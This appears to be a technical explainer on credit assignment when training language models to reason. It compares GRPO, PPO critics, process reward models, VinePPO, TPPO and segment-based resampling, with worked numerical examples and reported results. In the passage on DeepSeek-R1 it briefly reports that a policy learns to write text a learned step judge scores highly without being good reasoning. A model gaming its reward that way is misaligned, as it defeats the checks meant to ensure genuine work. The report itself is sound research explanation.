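# Fine-grained credit assignment for reasoning in language models

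## One reward for a whole solution

In reinforcement learning, credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each action in a sequence contributed to the final result. It arises when language models learn to reason. The model writes out a solution, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the whole solution more or less probable based on that check. Because the program checks only the final answer, it can't distinguish steps that brought the model closer to the answer from steps that did nothing or did damage.

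The problem gets worse as solutions get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, gives typical lengths of about 500 tokens for grade-school word problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to give individual steps, or even individual tokens, their own learning signal.

### Value, advantage and the policy gradient

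A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text it writes while working towards an answer is its reasoning trace, and a step is a stretch of the trace treated as a unit, such as a line of a derivation. The prefix is the prompt plus the trace written so far. For any prefix, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The policy, written $\pi_\theta$, is the model in training viewed as a rule that gives these probabilities, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. A rollout is a whole solution, or the rest of a partial one, sampled from the policy.

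An outcome reward depends only on the final result and is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on its first widely known reasoning model, describes how little machinery this takes: for mathematics a rule compares the answer in a box at the end with the known answer, and for programming a compiler tries the code on a set of test cases. (A second reward, with the same weight, went to traces in the required format.)

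Policy gradient methods turn such rewards into changes of the parameters. The policy writes some solutions, and training then raises the probability of tokens that did better than the policy usually does and lowers the probability of those that did worse. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, give a formula for the direction of the update, which in a shorter notation reads

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log p_t\Big]$$

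where the sum runs over the tokens of a solution and $p_t$ is the probability that the policy gave to token number $t$ after the prefix $s_t$. The gradient of the logarithm is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that token more probable. The factor $A_t$, the advantage, settles whether they move that way or the opposite way, and how far. Credit assignment is the business of choosing $A_t$.

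To define it one needs the value of a prefix, $V(s)$: the expected outcome reward when the current policy continues from there. With rewards of 0 and 1 the value is simply the chance of success. It belongs to the policy as much as to the text, since a prefix with a mistake in it can still have a high value if the model usually notices such mistakes. The advantage of a token is how much better it is than what the policy does on average from the same prefix. No reward arrives before the end, and adding a token to a prefix involves no further chance, so this comes to a difference of two values:

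$$A_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

with the value of a finished solution equal to its reward. The same subtraction works for a step of many tokens. If one adds up the advantages along a solution, all the values in the middle cancel and only the final reward minus the value of the bare prompt remains. A failed attempt at a problem that the model solves half the time therefore always has a total of −0.50 to distribute, and the open question is which steps should bear it.

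### What GRPO does with the reward

In practice nobody knows the values. The older algorithm PPO, short for Proximal Policy Optimization, estimates them with a critic, a second network that learns to predict the value of a prefix. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped the critic and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *STRIDE* (2026) still describes as widely used. GRPO samples a group of solutions to one problem and compares their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Every token of solution $i$ receives the advantage

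$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation.

Suppose the model writes eight solutions and four are right. The mean reward is 0.5, and the standard deviation is also 0.5 because every reward is 0.5 away from the mean. Every token of a right solution then gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and every token of a wrong one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. This standard deviation is calculated by dividing by the number of solutions, as in the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing by seven instead would shrink the results to ±0.94.

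The advantages depend on how hard the problem is. When only one solution in eight is right, each of its tokens gets about +2.65 and each token in the seven failures gets about −0.38, so a rare success is weighted heavily. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem in that round. *A Brief Overview* (2026) lists this as a weakness, along with the use of a single number for each solution. The full GRPO objective also limits how much one update can change a token's probability, penalizes drift away from a reference model, and in its original form averages over the tokens of each solution, but none of these parts accounts for what a token contributed.

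One of the four failed solutions has four steps. The model's chance of success is 0.50 at the start, then 0.50, 0.75, 0.25 and 0 after each step. The example is invented, but its numbers will be useful for comparing methods.

| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Advantage | GRPO's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −1 |
| 2. Finds a helpful substitution | 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −1 |
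| 3. Loses a minus sign | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.50 | −1 |
| 4. Calculates on and states a wrong answer | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −1 |

Step 2 was a good move, but GRPO penalizes its tokens as much as those of step 3, which did the most harm. (The two columns of advantages are on different scales because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so only their patterns are comparable.) The opposite error occurs in correct solutions, where a pointless detour or a false line that happened to do no harm gets +1 like everything else. *STRIDE* makes this criticism about redundant and spurious reasoning.

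Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the chance of success after each step of a model's solution to a mathematics problem and found one step that mattered. Once the model had written that step, it always finished correctly. Across a sample of problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, most steps changed the chance of success little or not at all.

*FIPO* (2026) contrasts PPO, which gives each token a distinct signal, with GRPO, which gives every token in a solution the same one. In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) derive this uniformity from two design choices. The reward comes only at the end, so the return from every token onward is the same. The group mean estimates the value of the prompt alone, so GRPO also subtracts the same baseline at every token. They describe GRPO as assigning credit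 between rollouts but not within them.

On average, GRPO still reinforces steps like step 2. Suppose the model continued many times from the end of step 2, with the group's mean and deviation staying at 0.5. Three in four continuations would succeed and give the step +1, and the fourth would give it −1, so the average would be +0.5, which has the right sign. GRPO subtracts the value of the prompt instead of the value of the current prefix, but this doesn't change the expected gradient. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so a quantity that is the same for all of them drops out. (The cancellation is not exact for GRPO, as Kazemnejad and colleagues note, because the mean includes the reward of the solution being scored.) Uniform credit does make the gradient noisier. Step 2 gets the wrong sign whenever the solution fails, and it takes many samples to average this out.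 An accurate estimate of the advantage would need fewer samples.

Mishra and colleagues also looked for signs of uniform credit in the gradient updates. They trained a small model, Nemotron-4B, on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K and stacked the gradient contributions of the solutions in a group into a matrix. Its effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that contribute substantially, stayed near 2 whether the group had two, four or eight solutions. This fits their account, but a group of two cannot exceed rank 2 in any case. The experiment also varied the group size and not the kind of credit, so it doesn't establish whether uniform credit is the cause.

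Coarse credit has worked remarkably well, so any method for finer credit has to improve on a process that already learns. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version of its R1 model that used reinforcement learning alone, on 16 solutions per question, each up to 32,768 tokens long at first and up to 65,536 later. The model's accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

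### Process reward models

The most direct remedy is to train a second model, called a process reward model (PRM), to score each step of a trace. Training a PRM requires examples of labeled steps.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used human labellers working for OpenAI to mark each step of a model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea. The data set, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team used labels only up to the first wrong step, partly because finding the first mistake takes a person about as much work as judging the whole solution without an answer key. They used their PRM to select the best of many sampled solutions to each problem. The selected solutions were right on 78.2% of 500 test problems from MATH, a higher share than with a reward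 model trained only on final answers. They did not use the PRM to train the model that writes the solutions.

Labeling steps by hand is expensive, but sampling can replace it. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. A model completes the solution eight times from the end of the step. The soft label is the fraction of completions that reach the right answer; the hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. They used PRMs trained on hard labels to reward Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, after each step during training. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when a reward model scored whole solutions. The method scales easily, and *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reports 1.5 million automatic step labels from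 the MATH training questions.

A hard label can mark a wrong step as good, though. After step 3 of the example, the chance of success is still 0.25, so the probability that at least one of eight completions succeeds is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 0.90. The step that lost the minus sign would therefore get a good label about 90% of the time.

The soft label would be about 0.25, which is a fair estimate of the value after step 3 but doesn't show whether the step is correct. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), at Alibaba's Qwen team, stress this difference in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, after trying both kinds of label. They trained PRMs on 860,000 solutions with labels from sampled completions, on the same solutions with labels from a language model as judge, and on 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K. In a test of finding the first wrong step,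 human labels gave the best average score, 56.5, compared with 46.5 for the language model's labels and 40.1 for the sampled ones. When the PRMs had to choose the best of eight solutions, sampled labels scored slightly higher than human ones, 65.9% to 64.9%, but a simple majority vote over the eight answers beat all the PRMs, at 66.2%. Labels that estimate the chance of success are suited to choosing among solutions but are a poor guide to where a solution goes wrong.

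DeepSeek has had mixed results with PRMs. *DeepSeekMath* tried GRPO with step scores, giving each token the sum of the normalized scores of the steps ending at or after it. On a model of 1.3 billion parameters, this variant beat the one with a single reward per solution. A year later the company left PRMs out of R1's training, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. First, it is hard to say what counts as a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, because labels from models may be too unreliable and labeling by people does not scale. Third, the policy finds text that a learned judge scores highly but that is not good reasoning, and retraining the judge to keep up takes computing power and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions or guiding a search, but not worth the added computation in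 large-scale training. The paper gives no measurements for this and adds that the failure does not prove the approach incapable of producing a good reasoning model. The difficulty of defining steps also affects any other method that assigns credit by step.

### Where else a finer signal could come from

Credit for individual steps or tokens can also come from several other sources. A critic can predict the chance of success from every prefix. The policy can instead continue several times from the same prefix, as in *VinePPO*, and the chance can be estimated by counting successes. Solutions that share a beginning and then diverge form a tree, in which the branches at each fork can be compared. Searching such a tree can produce training data in the form of traces and estimates of the value of their steps. Step-level verifiers judge one step at a time. They can be programs, like the checks in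 *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), or models that reason in writing before giving a verdict, like the judges in *StepWiser* (2025). Training can also weight tokens by statistics the policy already produces, such as its uncertainty about the next token. Finally, a copy of the model that is given the answer can rate the tokens that the model wrote without it, as in the on-policy self-distillation that *A Brief Overview* surveys.

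These signals measure different things. Zhang warns against folding predictive value, plausibility, information gain and causal contribution into a single unspecified "credit". Step 4 of the example shows how much the signals can differ. Suppose its arithmetic follows correctly from the line with the missing minus sign. Its advantage is −0.25, because the model had a one-in-four chance of recovering before the step and none after it. A verifier that checks only whether each line follows from the one before would pass it. A measure of the model's uncertainty might be near zero, because the calculation was routine. Judging whether a method's signal is accurate therefore requires knowing what quantity it estimates.

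## Learned value functions

PPO trains its critic, the network that predicts values, alongside the policy. This avoids extra sampling, but the signal for each token is only as accurate as the critic's predictions, which have often been poor on reasoning tasks.

### How PPO trains and uses a critic

The critic usually starts as a copy of the language model. Developers replace the output layer, which gives probabilities for the next token, with one that gives a single number $\hat V(s)$. Training on the policy's own solutions adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error

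$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\hat V(s_t) - R\big)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in a solution and $R$ its reward. All prefixes of a failed solution therefore have the same target, 0, including those from before anything went wrong. The critic can still learn different values for them, because the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average outcome. If three quarters of the continuations from a prefix succeed, the best prediction is 0.75. But a long prefix hardly ever occurs twice in training, so the critic has to generalize from solutions that merely resemble each other. The correct values also shift whenever the policy changes.

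PPO turns the predictions into advantages by way of the temporal-difference error, the change in predicted value when one more token arrives:

$$\delta_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

As before, a finished solution has its reward as its value. With exact predictions, $\delta_t$ would be the advantage itself. Because predictions are not exact, PPO usually applies generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which adds the later errors with shrinking weights:

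$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the first term remains. At λ = 1 the predictions in the middle cancel, which leaves $R - \hat V(s_t)$, the final reward minus the predicted value of the current prefix. For the failed four-step solution from the previous section, with exact values and whole steps as the units, GAE gives:

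| Step | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| 2. Finds a helpful substitution | +0.25 | −0.06 | −0.50 |
| 3. Loses a minus sign | −0.50 | −0.63 | −0.75 |
| 4. Calculates on and states a wrong answer | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

At λ = 1, the helpful substitution gets −0.50 because this solution failed, but the average over many continuations from the end of step 2 would be +0.25, its true advantage. The estimate is therefore right on average but noisy. Even a bad critic doesn't bias the gradient at λ = 1, because subtracting a wrong prediction leaves the expected gradient unchanged, for the same reason that subtracting GRPO's baseline does. A smaller λ reduces the variance from later steps but biases the gradient with the critic's errors.

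The choice of λ needs care when traces are long. At each token, the final reward is weighted by λ raised to the number of tokens between that token and the end. With λ = 0.95, a common default, that weight is about 0.6% at a distance of 100 tokens and practically zero at 1,000, so the critic alone provides the learning signal for most of a long trace. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) sets λ to about 0.99989, which gives the final reward a weight of 40% at the first token of an 8,192-token response. On a set of generated reasoning puzzles, this gave clearly higher rewards than λ = 1, though with only two seeds.

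*DeepSeek-R1* compares PPO with GRPO on MATH, using a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active at a time. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 and came close to it at λ = 1.0, the only two settings reported. PPO did better when it relied less on the critic, which suggests that errors in the critic's estimates hurt training at 0.95. At 1.0 the critic served only as a baseline, and PPO showed no visible gain over GRPO despite needing a second network of similar size to the policy. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory for the critic of a 7-billion-parameter model at 112 GB, including the optimizer's data.

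DeepSeek's explanation is that the outcome of a long trace is hard to predict from its beginning, because a model that reflects on its work may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on. This is a good reason to expect the critic to learn slowly, since a single outcome of 0 or 1 gives little information about a prefix from which either is likely. The value is still meaningful because it already accounts for mistakes that the policy will repair, but to estimate it the critic has to learn how the policy tends to revise its work as well as the mathematics.

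### Testing the predictions

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested how well a PPO critic estimates the value of partial solutions. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH and, at each step of its solutions, sampled 256 continuations to estimate the true value. They counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 0.05 of that estimate. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to only about 65%. It often gave high values to nearly hopeless partial solutions and low values to promising ones. Even a perfect critic would score below 100% on this test, because an estimate from 256 samples is off by more than 0.05 about one time in nine when the true value is 0.5.

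They also sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best one. For most of the training, the critic did little better than chance. On the same test, estimates from a few fresh continuations, which VinePPO uses in place of a critic, picked the best step with high accuracy. Many of the five candidates must have been nearly tied, since most steps barely change the chance of success, but that can't be the main reason the critic did poorly.

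The critic's errors also grew along the trace, although one might expect the outcome to be easier to predict near the end. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that memorization is the cause, since early steps resemble the training data while later ones are more varied.

Explained variance, the usual check on a critic, did not reveal any of this. It measures the share of the variation in rewards that the critic's predictions account for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can score well on this measure by learning which problems are easy, without being able to distinguish good next steps from bad ones.

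In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a newer model, Qwen3-8B-Base. They sampled 128 continuations at each of nine points along a solution and checked only whether the critic correctly predicted a rise or fall in the chance of success between neighboring points. An ordinary PPO critic was right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. In one solution, the model incorrectly wrote that an equation had only the solution x = 0, and its chance of success fell by 0.992, while the critic predicted a rise of 0.036.

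### Errors that the policy repairs

Another objection is that even a perfect critic might discourage the trial and error through which a model learns to check its work and change course. If the model can take either a step that leads straight to the answer or one that contains an error, the erroneous step has the lower value, so its advantage is negative and training makes it rarer. A reward for the final answer alone would reinforce the whole trace, including the error, provided the model recovered.

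How much an exact value punishes an error depends on what the policy does next. Take a prefix with a value of 0.80, followed by an error. If the model notices and repairs the error, its chance of success becomes 0.90; if it carries on without noticing, the chance becomes 0.15. These invented numbers give the following advantages for a policy that repairs such errors often and for one that seldom does:

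| | Repairs 8 in 10 | Repairs 2 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Value after the error | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Advantage of the error | −0.05 | −0.50 |
| Advantage of repairing it | +0.15 | +0.60 |
| Advantage of carrying on | −0.60 | −0.15 |

Under exact values, an error that the policy usually repairs lowers the value only slightly, and most of the blame goes to failing to notice it. When the policy rarely repairs an error, the error lowers the value a lot, but repairing it raises the value even more. Training on exact values would therefore teach the model to recover from errors.

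Outcome rewards also discourage the error on average. They reinforce it in traces that recover and penalize it in traces that don't, and their average effect is to push the policy in the same direction as exact advantages. Part of the objection still holds, because a value measures the prospects of the current policy and leaves out what the policy might learn by practicing. A promising approach that the model can't yet carry through has a low value, but it also earns few outcome rewards.

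The calculation assumes a critic that detects the repair. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) give examples of such a critic in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*. On a problem about packing squares, the model wrote the answer 1, retracted it and wrote 1/2, and the predicted value rose after the retraction. In another trace, the predicted value dropped at a wrong formula, before the model stated its final answer. They chose these traces as illustrations, so the examples show that such credit is possible but not how often the critic assigns it correctly.

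### TPPO and other changes to the critic

Several groups have tried to make critics more accurate. *VASPO* (2026) summarizes three earlier methods. VC-PPO trains the critic on sampled outcomes before the policy starts to learn and uses separate λs for the policy and the critic, VAPO adapts the advantage estimate to the length of the response, and GenAC has the critic reason in writing before it predicts a value. *Start Classifying* (2026) replaces the critic's squared-error loss with a classification loss. The critic predicts a probability distribution over 101 possible values, and PPO uses the average. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised the mean accuracy on five sets of competition problems from 15.88% to 18.74%. A classifier with only two classes, success and failure, reached 15.50%, so classification alone did not produce the gain.

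TPPO changes how the critic builds its predictions. An ordinary critic predicts the value of each prefix separately, and nothing in its design represents the change from one prefix to the next. Wang and colleagues start from the odds of success, $V/(1-V)$. By Bayes' rule, a new token $a_t$ changes the logarithm of the odds by

$$\log \frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}$$

The fraction compares how often the policy writes this token in continuations that succeed and in continuations that fail. The same rule applies to whole steps. In the four-step example, losing the minus sign lowers the value from 0.75 to 0.25 and the odds of success from 3 to 1/3, so the log-odds fall by about 2.2. The policy must therefore be nine times as likely to write that step in a continuation that fails as in one that succeeds.

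TPPO's critic outputs one such number at each token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the sum back into a probability. Training compares each probability with the final outcome using cross-entropy, a standard loss for predicted probabilities. Each increment affects all later predictions, so it receives a learning signal from all of them. The method needs no additional solutions or step labels. Bayes' rule describes the true values but doesn't guarantee that the critic learns the true increments.

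With eight solutions per problem, TPPO averaged 41.6% accuracy on seven mathematics tests with Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 34.6% for PPO and 35.4% for GRPO. With Qwen3-8B-Base, TPPO averaged 45.9%, PPO 37.5%, and GRPO 38.5%. With Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, TPPO scored only slightly higher than GRPO, 19.88% to 19.03%.

The critic improved much less. When Wang and colleagues held the policy fixed and gave both critics the same loss, adding up increments raised accuracy on the direction of change from 50.70% to 52.71%. During full training, TPPO's critic was 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points more accurate than PPO's over the last four checkpoints. They also report that the sign of the advantage was right 15 to 20 points more often, but this is weak evidence of finer credit. Their main experiments use λ = 1, where any prediction strictly between 0 and 1 makes the advantage positive after a success and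 negative after a failure. TPPO's predictions always lie in that range, but an ordinary critic's can fall outside it.

An ablation provides more direct evidence for the design. PPO with bounded predictions and the cross-entropy loss, but without the running sum, did better than ordinary PPO and worse than TPPO. The running sum seems to help the policy, but it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from locating good and bad steps.

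### Critics with other solutions in view

In-context value learning, a method from Manvi and colleagues, gives the critic other solutions to the same problem, each with its reward. To predict whether a partial solution will succeed, a critic needs information about what a right answer looks like and how the policy tends to continue. The average reward of the other solutions indicates how hard the problem is for the policy, and the critic can compare the partial solution with attempts that succeeded or failed.

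This extra material must exclude the solution being evaluated. If the critic received that solution's reward, it would repeat the reward as its prediction, and every advantage would be zero at λ = 1. Manvi and colleagues trained a critic with access to the reward to check this. Its training loss fell to zero, but its predictions did not correlate with useful token values.

One critic was trained from Qwen3-1.7B with 32 solutions to each problem and tested at nine points in each of 16 traces. Its squared error was 0.08 in the first third of the trace, 0.12 in the middle third and 0.02 in the last third, compared with 0.17, 0.29 and 0.05 for a critic without the other solutions. The second critic was a weak baseline, because its error of 0.29 in the middle third is worse than predicting 0.5 everywhere, which can never give a squared error above 0.25.

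The more accurate values made λ = 0 usable. The policy trained on 1,024 new solutions, with these results on the 2025 AIME problems:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.48% |
| GRPO | 18.96% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0.99 | 17.29% |
| PPO, in-context critic, λ = 0.99 | 16.56% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0 | 11.46% |
| PPO, in-context critic, λ = 0 | 29.27% |

At λ = 0, the final reward enters the advantage only at the last token, so the improvement to 29.27% has to come from the critic's values. This is the most direct evidence here that a learned critic can supply useful credit within a solution. The comparison with GRPO is less even because the critic had learned from many older solutions that GRPO did not use. At λ = 0.99, the final reward's weight drops below 1% for tokens more than about 460 from the end. Solutions run up to 32,000 tokens, so this setting does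 not rely mostly on the final reward, as Manvi and colleagues say it does. The table therefore doesn't show how the in-context critic would do as a baseline at λ = 1. The experiment also covers only one small model, and the critic stayed fixed while the policy learned.

Venkatraman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy using critics that received extra information, either the correct answer or the other solutions in the group. They set λ = 1, where this information can only reduce noise. These critics led to higher rewards than ordinary critics in all four experiments, and higher rewards than the group mean in the three experiments that included it. The largest gain over an ordinary critic came on Sudoku, where judging a half-filled grid means knowing whether it can still be completed, which is easy to check with the solved grid.

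*Trust the Critic More* (2026) trains the policy on unfinished solutions by replacing the final reward with the critic's scores. Once a problem meets readiness criteria, the policy writes several continuations of equal length from a prefix of an earlier solution, and the critic scores the point where each one ends. Each continuation is limited to 10,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 for a full solution. The critic then trains on the average of its own predictions, so its errors can affect both its later training and the policy.

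## Estimating the worth of a step by resampling

Resampling estimates the value of a prefix by having the policy finish the solution several times from that prefix and taking the share of right answers. The estimate is noisy, but unlike a critic's prediction, it doesn't depend on how well a second network generalizes, which is where critics tend to fail. Math-Shepherd used these estimates to label steps for a PRM. VinePPO skips the PRM and uses the estimates directly in training, with fresh continuations from the current policy.

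### How VinePPO scores a step

Resampling works because a language model's state is only the text so far. Feeding a prefix back to the model returns it to that point, whereas returning a robot to an earlier moment would require restoring its surroundings. Kazemnejad and colleagues use this property to replace PPO's critic, leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

In each round the policy writes ordinary solutions, which VinePPO cuts into steps by simple rules such as line breaks. From each boundary, the policy then samples $K$ continuations $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$. The estimated value of the prefix $s$ is their average reward:

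$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k)$$

The advantage of a step is the value estimate after it minus the value estimate before it, and every token in the step receives that advantage. PPO then updates the policy on the original solutions. VinePPO uses the extra continuations only to estimate values, because it has no credit estimates for the steps inside them.

With unlimited continuations, the steps of the failed four-step solution would get their true advantages of 0, +0.25, −0.50 and −0.25, which sum to the outcome minus the starting value. With a limited number, each estimate varies from one attempt to the next. A continuation succeeds with probability $V$, so the average of $K$ rewards has variance $V(1-V)/K$, and the variances on the two sides of a step add up. For step 2 and $K = 9$, the standard error, or typical size of the error, is

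$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.75 \times 0.25}{9}} \approx 0.22$$

| Step | True advantage | Standard error, K = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0 | 0.24 |
| 2. Finds a helpful substitution | +0.25 | 0.22 |
| 3. Loses a minus sign | −0.50 | 0.20 |
| 4. Calculates on and states a wrong answer | −0.25 | 0.14 |

The error for step 2 is nearly as large as its effect. Its estimate is negative about 8% of the time and exactly zero another 10%. Step 1 contributes nothing, yet its estimated advantage is nonzero about four times in five. Step 4 has the smallest error because the solution ends there and its reward is known. Errors in neighboring steps are also linked. If the nine continuations from the end of step 2 score unusually low by chance, the estimate for step 2 is too low and the estimate for step 3 is too high by the same amount.

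These errors are zero on average, so the expected gradient is correct for any $K$, even 1. Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations.

The invented solution is a hard case because estimates are noisiest when the true value is near 0.5. When Kazemnejad and colleagues gave VinePPO the same accuracy test as PPO's critic, 70 to 90% of its estimates were within 0.05 of the reference value. Nine continuations can only give multiples of 1/9, none of which is within 0.05 of 0.5. Most prefixes in the test must therefore have had values close to 0 or 1, where a few continuations are enough. Unlike the critic's predictions, VinePPO's estimates also became more accurate towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute this to the policy's continuations varying less once it has more text to build on.

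### Results on short solutions

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on GSM8K and MATH. They first fine-tuned each model on worked solutions. Every reinforcement learning method then trained on 64 solutions per problem, not counting VinePPO's extra continuations. With $K = 9$, the accuracies on the test problems were:

| Method | RhoMath, GSM8K | RhoMath, MATH | DeepSeekMath, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath, MATH |
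|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40.3% | 15.5% | 69.6% | 32.8% |
| GRPO | 44.6% | 17.8% | 74.8% | 36.4% |
| PPO | 50.1% | 18.1% | 78.9% | 42.8% |
| VinePPO | 53.4% | 23.0% | 80.1% | 46.0% |

The comparison with PPO is the most informative, because the two methods differ only in their value estimates and VinePPO used settings tuned for PPO. VinePPO's gain over PPO was larger on MATH (4.9 and 3.2 points) than on GSM8K (3.3 and 1.2 points), which has easier problems. At equal training accuracy, VinePPO also had the highest test accuracy.

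In a trial with RhoMath on MATH, accuracy was 19.9% with one continuation per boundary, 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine, compared with 18.1% for PPO. With one continuation, the estimated advantage of any step before the last can only be −1, 0 or +1, and the standard error for step 2 of the example would be 0.66. Training with these crude estimates still gave higher accuracy than training with PPO's critic, presumably because their errors, unlike the critic's systematic ones, cancel over many solutions.

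Generating the continuations made each VinePPO iteration up to 5 times slower than a PPO iteration for RhoMath and up to 2 times slower for DeepSeekMath. But on the same hardware, VinePPO matched PPO's peak accuracy on MATH in 9 times fewer gradient steps and 3.0 times less time for RhoMath, and in 2.8 times fewer steps and 1.51 times less time for DeepSeekMath. In the trial with different values of $K$, generating more continuations also led to faster progress per hour.

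These are early results from small models whose solutions were limited to 1,024 tokens. A solution to a MATH problem has about eight steps on average. If the steps are equally long and each continuation is as long as the text it replaces, generating nine continuations from every boundary takes about 40 times as many tokens as the original solution. Hardware can generate many short continuations in parallel, which helps to explain why the iterations slowed down by much less than a factor of 40. For a trace of 30,000 tokens and 100 steps, the same calculation gives about 450 times the original, or 13.6 million tokens. Longer traces have both more boundaries and longer continuations, so the number of tokens generated grows with the square of the trace's length.

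### Longer segments and low-probability tokens

Dividing a solution in fewer places means fewer continuations are needed. *Segment Policy Optimization* (SPO; Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides a solution into segments that need not be complete thoughts. It estimates a segment's advantage as VinePPO does for a step, with nine continuations from each boundary. To place the boundaries, SPO treats tokens to which the policy gave a probability below 0.9 as cutpoints and puts the same number of cutpoints in each segment, five in the main experiment.

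The reason for this choice is that tokens the policy was almost certain to write can hardly change the value. Let $p$ be the probability of a token, $V'$ the value after it and $V_{\text{other}}$ the average value after the tokens that the policy might have written instead. The value before the token is $pV' + (1-p)V_{\text{other}}$, so the advantage is

$$A = (1-p)\,(V' - V_{\text{other}})$$

Values lie between 0 and 1, so a token with probability 0.99 has an advantage of at most 0.01 in either direction, though the advantages of a long run of such tokens can add up. A low probability makes a large advantage possible but doesn't guarantee one.

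SPO also applies a mask, so that only the cutpoints in a segment receive its advantage and enter the policy update. Using RhoMath on GSM8K, SPO reached 56.7% with the mask and 55.0% without it, compared with the 53.4% that Kazemnejad and colleagues report for VinePPO. SPO with the mask also generated its training data in less time than VinePPO.

Guo and colleagues then added the mask to GRPO, which uses no continuations from the middle of a solution. GRPO's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 53.6%, about as high as VinePPO's. On this task, restricting the update to uncertain tokens recovered most of SPO's advantage over GRPO with almost no extra computation. Guo and colleagues suggest that the mask directs credit to the tokens that matter and may also reduce overfitting. SPO with the mask was still 3.1 points more accurate than GRPO with it, and this smaller gap better measures what the continuations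 added.

Segments with two cutpoints did slightly better than segments with five, but segments with 100, which cover most of a short solution, did much worse. Placing boundaries by cutpoints also gave higher accuracy than placing them at line breaks or after a fixed number of tokens, even though it used the fewest continuations. With DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, SPO did about as well as VinePPO with far fewer boundaries.

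For longer traces, Guo and colleagues switch to fixed segments of 600 tokens and arrange the continuations in a tree, so that solutions with a common beginning supply one another's value estimates and all of them can serve as training data. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, first with a limit of 2,000 tokens and then with 4,000. The results on 500 MATH problems depended on the limit in the test:

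| Limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO with a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2K tokens | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4K tokens | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32K tokens | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

SPO's lead over GRPO nearly disappears when the model has enough tokens to finish, so SPO seems mainly to have taught it to reach the answer in fewer tokens. GRPO ran without the mask in this experiment, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the segment estimates.

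### Steps or single tokens

Two cutpoints per segment are slightly better than five, but He and Li argue in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (September 2026) that going down to single tokens quickly requires too many continuations. Whatever the unit, the noise in an estimated advantage depends on the number of continuations and the two values being compared. A smaller unit usually has a smaller effect, and the number of continuations needed to detect an effect grows inversely with the square of its size.

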